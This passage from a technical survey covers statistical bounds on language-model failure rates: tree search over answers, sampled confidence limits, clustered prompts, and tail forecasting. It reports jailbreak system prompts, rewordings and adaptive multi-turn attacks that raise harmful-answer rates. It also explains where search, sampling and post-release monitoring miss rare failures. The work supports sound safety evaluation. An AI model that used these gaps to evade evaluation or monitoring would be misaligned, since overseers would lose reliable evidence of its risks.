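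The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts, so the bounds can still be wrong for the dangerous ones. Suppose that 90% of prompts never produce an unsafe answer, that the rest always do so at the first attempt, and that every prompt gets a bound of 100. The bounds are correct for 90% of prompts, as guaranteed, but wrong for every prompt that can fail. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with unusually high or low bounds and assuming that the 90% still applies to them. A company would make this mistake if it removed its usage limits only for prompts with high bounds.

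## Computing certain bounds by searching the tree of answers

The guarantees so far rest on random samples, so each has some chance of being wrong. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities can remove this chance by exploring the possible answers branch by branch and adding up their probabilities. These bounds are certain but often wide.

### Two expansions of a small tree

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and a path that reaches the end-of-text token is a complete answer. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's answer begins with those tokens. Expanding an unfinished answer means running the network on it once, which gives the probability of every possible next token.

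Suppose a model has only three tokens: "sorry", the secret "4417" and the end-of-text token. An answer fails if it contains the secret. The first expansion, of the empty answer, gives these probabilities:

- "sorry": 0.70
- "4417": 0.05
- end of text: 0.25

Any answer that starts with the secret fails however it continues. These answers have a total probability of 5%, so the failure probability is at least 5%. The empty answer is complete and harmless, and it has a probability of 25%, so the failure probability is at most 75%. The remaining 70% belongs to answers that are still unresolved.

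The second expansion continues from "sorry". The model now ends the answer with probability 0.8, gives the secret with probability 0.1 and repeats "sorry" with probability 0.1. Multiplying each by 0.70 gives 0.56, 0.07 and 0.07.

| | Failing | Harmless and complete | Unresolved | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0–100% |
| After one expansion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 5–75% |
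| After two expansions | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 12–19% |

In general, if $F$ is the set of failing branches found so far and $S$ the set of complete harmless answers, then

$$\sum_{y\in F}\pi(y\mid x)\;\le\; p\;\le\; 1-\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y\mid x)$$

The lower bound is the failure probability if every answer in the unresolved branches is harmless, and the upper bound is the probability if they all fail, so the true value must lie between the two. Because these bounds are certain, there is no error probability alpha to divide, and the evaluator can stop at any point or search any number of prompts without weakening the guarantee.

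### Failures that no later text can undo

The search in the example counted "4417" as a failure before the answer had ended. It can do this only when the property is prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of an acceptable answer also satisfies it. Once an answer violates such a property, every continuation violates it too. "The answer never contains the secret" is prefix-closed. So is an upper limit on ROUGE-L recall, because extra words can't shorten the longest matching series.

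Other requirements can only be checked on a complete answer. An unfinished program that doesn't compile may only be missing its last bracket, and medical advice that doesn't yet contain a warning may still include one in its final sentence. The search can handle these requirements too, but it has to follow each branch to the end before scoring it.

A classifier's judgments may not be prefix-closed, because it might flag an insult and then stop flagging the text once the next words show that the insult was a quotation. *BEAVER*, whose search tool has the same name, avoids this problem by counting an answer as toxic if the classifier gives any beginning of it a score of at least 0.5. This makes the property prefix-closed by definition, but the failure probability can be higher than if only complete answers were scored.

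Scoring partial answers reduces the number of expansions the search needs. *BEAVER* illustrates this with a toy model that writes shell commands, where any command that deletes files or changes permissions is a failure. When the search scores only complete answers, it stops after eight expansions and bounds the failure probability between 9% and 42%. When it can also score partial answers, it stops after five, and the lower bound rises to 17%.

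An earlier version of *BEAVER* worked only with prefix-closed properties. The November 2026 version also accepts scorers that need the whole answer, and uses early checks only to save time.

### How BEAVER chooses what to expand

The tool stores every beginning it has explored, with its probability, in a tree called a token trie. The tips of this tree form the frontier. At each step, the tool takes the most probable unresolved tip. If the tip is a complete answer, the tool scores it and moves one of the two bounds. Otherwise, the tool expands it. The search ends when every unresolved tip has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the tool uses up its budget.

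*BEAVER* proves that no other order of expansion reaches the tolerance in fewer runs of the network. A beginning is never more probable than the shorter beginning it extends, so any search has to expand every unfinished beginning whose probability is above the tolerance. The tool expands only those, and there are fewer than 32,000 of them with a tolerance of 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens.

This result covers how long the search takes to reach the tolerance, but not how wide the interval is at that point. The interval can still be wide because many small branches can add up to a lot of probability. In the shell example, every unresolved branch was below the 8% tolerance, but together they held 33% of the probability.

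A real vocabulary can have about 150,000 tokens, too many to store at every step. The tool therefore keeps at most 500 tokens per expansion, chosen from the most probable tokens that together hold 99% of the probability, and at most 10,000 unfinished beginnings. It counts everything it discards as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid for the full distribution at a temperature of 1. The interval between the bounds can't be narrower than the discarded probability, which averaged 0.15% for the test with the shortest answers and about 2% for the other two.

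### What the search found

*BEAVER* tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: revealing email addresses from a leaked collection, writing insecure C or C++ code, and producing toxic text. Each test used 300 prompts, each of which paired an ordinary benchmark request with a system prompt written to break the model's safety training. The high failure rates therefore don't describe normal use. Answers were limited to 16 tokens in the email test and 32 in the others.

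A prompt counted as risky if the search proved a failure probability above 10%, safe if it proved one below 10%, and open otherwise. The bounds in the table are averages over the 300 prompts:

| Model | Leaked addresses | Toxic text | Toxicity prompts: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
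| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The search worked very well for email addresses, which are short and leave little room for variation, and needed only 15 to 26 runs of the network per prompt. For toxicity, the intervals were 21 to 39 percentage points wide. For insecure code, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained unresolved for each model.

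More computation narrows the intervals slowly. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 50 times as many runs of the network and shrank the average interval by only a third, from 27 to 18 points. On insecure code, the average interval shrank from 39 to 15 points with 28 times as much computation.

Part of the difficulty is that a model can word a refusal in many ways. *BEAVER* also tested reasoning models, by sampling a chain of reasoning and then searching the answers that could follow it. In the toxicity test, 301 of the 500 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse. Of these 301, the search proved the answer safe for only one and risky for nine. For the rest, the refusals were spread over so many wordings that most fell below the tolerance.

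Stricter decoding settings remove much of this variety. With a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, the average interval for Qwen3-4B on insecure code was 1.1 points wide, and 9 prompts stayed open instead of 144. A company that deploys a model with fixed settings like these could get much tighter bounds for its own product.

The bounds are exact only for the probabilities that the network computed during the search, which can shift a little between runs. When the researchers repeated a test, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category.

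### A weak opponent

*BEAVER* reports that its search proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the computation. For insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many prompts risky with two-thirds of the computation. But this sampling method is unusual. It draws answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers, so repeated answers add nothing. Like the tree search, it gives certain bounds.

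Most evaluators who sample would count failures and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, which would settle many of these prompts quickly. The average toxicity search ran the network 538 times, about enough to sample 17 answers of 32 tokens. Six failures among 17 answers would show, with 99% confidence, that the failure probability is above 10%. A prompt with a failure probability of 68%, the average lower bound for Gemma-3-12B, would produce at least six failures 99.9% of the time. For failures this common, the search takes about as much computation as sampling, but its bound is certain rather than held with 99% confidence.

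### Steering the search towards failures

Expanding the most probable branches first is a poor way to find rare failures, because a well-trained model will put most of its probability on refusals. Nazeri and colleagues instead steer the search towards harmful text. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers from a model without restrictions and average the activations each set produces inside the model under test. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search then favours branches that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. It uses half of its budget to explore and the other half to follow promising branches to the end.

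The direction is a heuristic and may be wrong. The lower bound is still valid, because it includes only the probabilities of failing branches that the search has reached. A bad direction can only make the bound lower than it could be.

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on Phi-4 and two small Llama models, using requests for help with explosives, hacking and robbery. In most of the experiments, the scorer checked whether the answer contained any word from a list. One list included ordinary words such as "fire", which a refusal could also contain.

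In one test of Llama-3.2-3B at a temperature of 1, the search found failures with a budget of 1,000 tokens and proved a failure probability of at least 4 in 10 million. At that rate, direct sampling would need more than two million answers, on average, to produce one failure. It found none in this test, and its Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability was 5.2% at 95% confidence.

That budget is also why the upper limit is so loose. For tests without failures, Nazeri and colleagues report limits from 3.8% to 28.4%, which correspond to about 95 and 11 sampled answers. With 1,024 answers and no failures, the same formula would give 0.36%. The evaluator would still know only that the failure probability is between 4 in 10 million and 4 in a thousand.

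The search can also miss nearly all the failures. For one request about hacking, about 10% of the answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1 failed, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the failure rate was 2.7%. The search gave a lower bound of 6 in 10<sup>16</sup>. This bound was correct, but anyone who took it as an estimate would have thought the model extremely safe.

*BEAVER* compared the two searches on 50 toxicity prompts and 50 insecure-code prompts, using its own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the steered search proved 20 prompts risky, while expanding the most probable branches proved 47. The steered search also did worse in the other three comparisons. However, a prompt counted as risky only if the model failed on it more than 10% of the time, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rare failures that steering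 is meant to find.

### Why a lower bound can't support a safety claim

A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If the search finds failing answers with a total probability of 2%, a developer who promised a failure rate below 1% has broken that promise, and further testing can't change this. If the search finds no failures, there may still be some in branches it hasn't reached.

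A positive lower bound means little if it is small enough. Without a top-p or top-k cut, a model can in principle produce any text. Some of the lower bounds that Nazeri and colleagues report are below 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. No user will see a failure that rare, so such a bound matters only if the true failure probability is much higher.

Only a low upper bound supports a claim of safety, and tree search has great difficulty producing one because it has to find complete harmless answers that together hold almost all of the probability. Suppose a model always refuses, but its refusal involves 20 choices between two equally likely words. There are then about a million possible refusals, each with a probability of about one in a million. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search stops after 1,023 runs of the network, before it has completed a single answer, and its bounds are still 0% and 100%. Sampling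 is affected only by the share of answers that fail, not by the number of possible answers. The same computation would produce 51 sampled answers of 20 tokens, and if all of them were harmless, the upper limit at 99% confidence would be 8.6%.

*BEAVER*'s threshold also makes its "safe" label weak. A prompt with a failure probability just below 10% counts as safe, but a user who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one failure.

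### What each method needs

Tree search requires next-token probabilities, and the steered version also requires the model's internal activations. It can therefore be used only on open models or by developers testing their own models, whereas sampling requires only the text of the answers.

The scorer has to be fast, because the search calls it far more often than a sampling test using similar compute would. In the toxicity test, *BEAVER* checked the text after every token, and the small classifier accounted for 73% of the running time. Searching one prompt took about two minutes on average. Using a large language model as the scorer would make the search much slower, and human graders would be too slow to use. The scorer must also always give the same text the same verdict, since otherwise the failure probability would be undefined.

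Scorer errors are easier to correct in a lower bound from a search than in a sampled failure rate. The bound is a sum of the probabilities of particular answers, and a few answers often make up most of it. People can read those and subtract the probability of any that the scorer flagged by mistake. The result is a valid lower bound on real failures if they have checked every branch still included in the sum. The upper bound can't be corrected this way, because it depends on the scorer having been right about every answer it accepted.

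Answer length is the hardest limit to overcome. The experiments in *BEAVER* stopped at 32 tokens, about two sentences. The number of branches above the tolerance grows with the length and variety of the answers. Sampling a chain of reasoning first and searching only the final answer helps if that answer is short, but the guarantee then covers only the sampled chains.

An evaluator with access to the probabilities can also combine the two methods by searching the common answers and sampling from the rest. Suppose a search finds no failures but leaves 20% of the probability unresolved, including the discarded tokens. The evaluator then draws 1,024 answers that begin in the unresolved branches, choosing each branch in proportion to its probability. If none fails, then with 99% confidence at most 0.45% of the unresolved part fails. The total failure probability is therefore at most 0.2 × 0.45%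 = 0.09%, a fifth of the limit that the same number of ordinary samples would give.

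## From one prompt to many

A bound computed from answers to one prompt covers only that prompt. Scholten and colleagues call this the main limitation of their framework. They analysed fixed inputs to limit computation, and suggest that later work cover all inputs within a certain edit distance, meaning every text that a few small changes to the prompt can produce. A company that wants a failure rate for its users also has to account for randomness in which prompts those users send.

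### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewrites contained no jailbreaks and mostly kept the original meaning. The researchers estimated each rewrite's failure probability by importance sampling and found that rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite.

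Shifts this large depend partly on the tiny starting values, which importance sampling can put far too low. Direct sampling avoids this problem. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites |
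|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Changes in meaning may explain some of the difference. In one published pair, the rewrite of a request about fraud leaves out the stated intention to deceive. But real users vary their requests in the same way, so finding no failures with one wording is only weak evidence about how the model will respond to another.

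### One answer for each prompt

The simplest way to cover many prompts is to draw them independently from a population, such as last month's user queries, and sample one answer to each. Every trial then fails with the same probability,

$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[p(x)\big]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $p(x)$ is the failure probability for prompt $x$. The trials are independent, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies without any change. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the 99% upper limit on the average failure probability is 0.046%. The evaluator doesn't need to know $p(x)$ for any single prompt.

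Drawing 100 answers to each of 100 prompts also gives 10,000 answers, but these are not 10,000 independent trials, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. For a yes-or-no scorer,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(p(x)\big)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

With $m$ answers per prompt, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than for the same number of independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

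$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $m$ is 100, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 10,000 answers then measure the average failure rate only as precisely as 198 independent answers would.

A correlation of 0.5 can easily arise. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 fails half the time and the others never fail. The average failure probability is 0.5%, and $\rho$ is about 0.5. A random set of 100 prompts will contain none of the bad ones 37% of the time, and in those cases none of the 10,000 answers will fail. An evaluator who pooled the answers would then report an upper limit of 0.046%, about an eleventh of the true rate. The limit would therefore fall below the true rate in 37% of runs, instead of the intended 1%.

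Replacing 10,000 with 198 in the formula doesn't solve the problem, because a test without failures gives no information about $\rho$. A limit that holds for every population has to allow for prompts that always fail. If 4.5% of prompts always failed, a random set of 100 would contain none of them 1% of the time. The valid 99% limit after a test without failures is therefore 4.5%, the same as with one answer per prompt. The other 9,900 answers don't lower this limit on the average failure rate, but they support the stronger claim, with 99% confidence, that at most 4.5% of randomly drawn prompts would produce any failure in 100 answers.

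Repeated answers are still useful when good prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs $C$ times as much as one more scored answer, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

answers per prompt. With $\rho$ at 0.5 and prompts that cost as much as 100 answers, this gives 10.

### Error bars over benchmark questions

Ordinary benchmarks have the same two levels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, so the score is an estimate and needs a standard error. The standard error should be larger when questions share material. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points when Miller ignored the shared passages and 1.34 when he accounted for them. The variance is therefore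 about 9 times larger (the design effect), so the benchmark is about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. If every passage had the same number of questions, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on questions about the same passage.

Miller also shows how little repeated answers can help. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

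$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a question's true mean score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers to one question. If the mean scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two terms are 1/12 and 1/6 for a single answer. A second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, and reducing the rest requires more questions.

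Greedy decoding removes the second term but can increase the first. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, it turns every question's mean score into 0 or 1, which raises the first term from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is then the same as with one sampled answer per question. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores less noisy.

These standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent scores approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The paper finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly, while Bayesian intervals and better-suited frequentist methods are much more reliable. For example, if a model answers 48 of 50 questions correctly, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval from 90.6%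 to 101.4%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 86.3% to 99.5%.

The remaining obstacle may be a lack of convenient software more than a lack of theory. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that computes clustered standard errors and compares models question by question, and it describes every method in the library as decades old.

### Rewordings of a forgotten question

Cheng and colleagues apply two-level sampling to unlearning. Their Fully Probabilistic Evaluation takes a question from the forget set and works as follows:

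1. A language model rewrites the question many times.
2. The unlearned model answers the original question and each rewrite several times.
3. The evaluator keeps a rewrite if the model gives its own answers at least as high an average probability as it gives its answers to the original question.
4. The evaluator scores several answers to each question that remains and applies the bounds of Scholten and colleagues to all the scores together.

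The third step selects questions that the model answers confidently. On a TOFU forget set of 200 questions, confidence and leakage tended to rise together across rewrites, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 for most questions.

Rewording the questions recovered information that the original wording did not. A Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO gave the wrong name for a fictional author when Cheng and colleagues used the original question, but the right name when they reworded it. Among the Harry Potter questions, the method found some with a leakage score above 0.6 that had not looked high-risk when the researchers sampled answers to only the original wording.

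The statistical guarantee is much weaker than the name suggests. The paper gives neither the number of rewrites and answers nor the confidence level. Pooling the scores also ignores the correlation between scores for answers to the same rewrite. A bound on the mean can still hold for the rewrites in the test, but it doesn't extend to new rewrites from the same source. To cover those, the evaluator would average the scores for each rewrite and treat each average as one observation. With 100 rewrites and an alpha of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality then adds a margin of 0.15, however many answers each rewrite gets.

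Some of the published figures look like estimates rather than bounds. The paper lists a standard-deviation bound of 0.032 for the best method on Llama-2-7B, but a valid bound based on the DKW inequality would need about 1.7 million answers per question to get that low at 99% confidence. The figure is probably an ordinary sample standard deviation.

The filter also changes the population of questions, because it keeps risky ones by design. This suits a stress test, but the resulting leakage rate is not the rate ordinary users would see.

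### Whole conversations

A user can also approach a harmful goal over several turns. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, compute bounds for randomly generated conversations with a method called C3LLM, which they presented at ICLR in 2026. They started from harmful goals in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful queries, and the researchers linked pairs of queries that were moderately similar in meaning. A random process then chose five different queries for each conversation. They used four such processes:

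- random queries, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front of it;
- a path along the links;
- a path along the links that ends close to the harmful goal;
- an adaptive path, which prefers queries closer to the goal after the model answers and queries further from it after the model refuses.

A conversation counted as a failure if the judge, GPT-4o, found that any answer in it revealed the harmful information. Wang and colleagues tested 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario and process, they sampled 50 conversations and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the cybercrime scenarios:

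| Model | Random queries with jailbreaks | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |

The paper's headline result, a certified lower bound of 70% for the worst model, comes from the figure for DeepSeek-R1. This bound corresponds to 42 or 43 failures in 50 conversations. Because it is a median, half of the scenarios had lower limits below it. Each lower limit also has a 2.5% chance of being too high, so 40 scenarios will produce up to one such error on average.

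Apart from judge errors, these intervals are guarantees, because the conversations are independent draws from a fully specified process. This is true even of the adaptive path, since the rule for reacting to refusals is part of the process and each conversation starts afresh. But the guarantee covers only an attacker who follows that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b look much safer against random queries with jailbreaks than against the adaptive path, while DeepSeek-R1 looks less safe against the random queries.

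A sample of 50 conversations can prove that a model is dangerous, but it is far too small to prove that a model is safe. The interval for Nova Premier matches 50 conversations without a failure, and its upper end is still a failure rate of 7.1%.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Average failure rates can hide a few very risky prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the failure probability of the worst prompt among many future ones from a much smaller test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

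1. Estimate the failure probability $p$ for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds.

If the line has slope $a$, which is negative, the failure probability $p_n$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds follows a power law:

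$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{1/a}$$

where $C$ is a constant from the fit. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability above 1 in a million, and the worst has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a drop of a third. The power law predicts another drop of a third for every further tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test came close to that.

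The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory allows two other shapes for the tail, and the test results can't show which of the three applies beyond the largest values observed. Because the fit uses only ten points, the forecast also depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

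In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other wording. The researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

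Angell and colleagues replace the fixed text with their importance-sampling estimates and don't fit a curve to the tail. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewrites from their wording experiment to an evaluation set and used it to estimate $F$. The resulting predictions closely matched the other 70%.

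This test was easier than it looks because each request had 25 rewrites, and the chance that the evaluation set contained none of them was only about 1 in 7,500. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests. To test it on new requests, the researchers would have to keep all rewrites of a request on the same side of the split.

Without a curve for the tail, the formula also can't extrapolate beyond the evaluation set. If one of the set's roughly 2,300 rewrites exceeds $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of the other 5,400 does is 90%. If none exceeds $\tau$, the predicted chance is zero.

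A guarantee would have to be much more conservative. If none of 2,300 independently drawn prompts exceeds $\tau$, then with 99% confidence at most 0.2% of all prompts do. But if the true share were 0.2%, at least one of the next 5,400 prompts would almost certainly exceed $\tau$. Jones and colleagues get more informative answers by assuming a shape for the tail. Their forecasts are therefore extrapolations with no stated probability of error, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. By contrast, Davidov and colleagues' method for predicting the first unsafe answer guarantees that a chosen share of its bounds will hold for new prompts.

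### Random inputs and greedy answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the opposite case, in which the prompt is random and each prompt has a fixed answer. They estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. The prompts come from distributions with exact formal descriptions, such as one that draws each token independently, with separate probabilities for each position.

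Importance sampling over inputs can estimate very small probabilities in this setting by searching for inputs that trigger the target token. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets this search often finds no such input, so the estimate is zero. The paper's method splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones, each a step towards a higher score for the target token. For example, a probability of one in a million could become six steps of one in ten, each easy to sample.

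Both papers focus on estimates rather than bounds with a stated confidence. Wu and Hilton also use inputs that are far from what people type, and their target is a single token, so their results don't translate directly into a failure rate for users.

### When users and attackers choose the prompts

Every method in this section needs a distribution of prompts, but the prompts that users and attackers send may not follow it. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. An upper limit of 0.2% on the average failure rate would be correct, but once someone posts a failing prompt online, everyone who copies it gets a failure. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model.

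Evaluators can avoid the assumption by fixing a set of prompts and bounding the failure probability of each one. The result then holds whichever prompts in the set people use. This works for a short list, such as the templates that a company's own software sends to a model, but the edit-distance sets that Scholten and colleagues suggest grow very quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two. Certifying with 99% confidence that the model fails at most 0.45% of the time on all the one-token variants would take about 4,100 clean answers to each, or 4.1 billion in total.

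For sets this large, evaluators can only search for the worst prompt. If they find a bad one, sampling fresh answers to it gives a valid lower limit on the worst failure probability in the set, but a search that finds none gives no upper limit. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it explores the wrong kind of attack.

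Another option is to reweight the test results to match the people who will use the model. If no kind of prompt is more than $W$ times as common in deployment as in the test, then

$$\bar p_{\text{deployment}} \le W\,\bar p_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose medical questions made up 10% of the test but make up 50% of real use, and nothing else has changed. Then $W$ is 5, and a test limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. An evaluator who knew the real mix in advance could have drawn prompts in those proportions and kept the limit at 0.1%.

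Reweighting fails for prompts that the test could never have included, because no finite $W$ covers them. If 1% of queries come from attackers who use a technique invented after the test, all of those queries might succeed. Any upper bound on the overall failure rate must then be at least 1%, unless we assume something more about the attackers.

Monitoring after release avoids this problem by sampling the prompts people actually send, including new kinds as they appear. A provider can score a random sample of conversations every day and use a confidence sequence to update the limit without weakening the guarantee. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest failure probability among recent prompts to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk.

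The drawback is that the provider learns about failures only after they happen. Suppose a model answers a million queries a day and fails on 1 in 100,000, and the provider checks 10,000 random answers a day. The provider would need about 46 days to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, and by then users would have received about 460 failed answers. The provider also can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.
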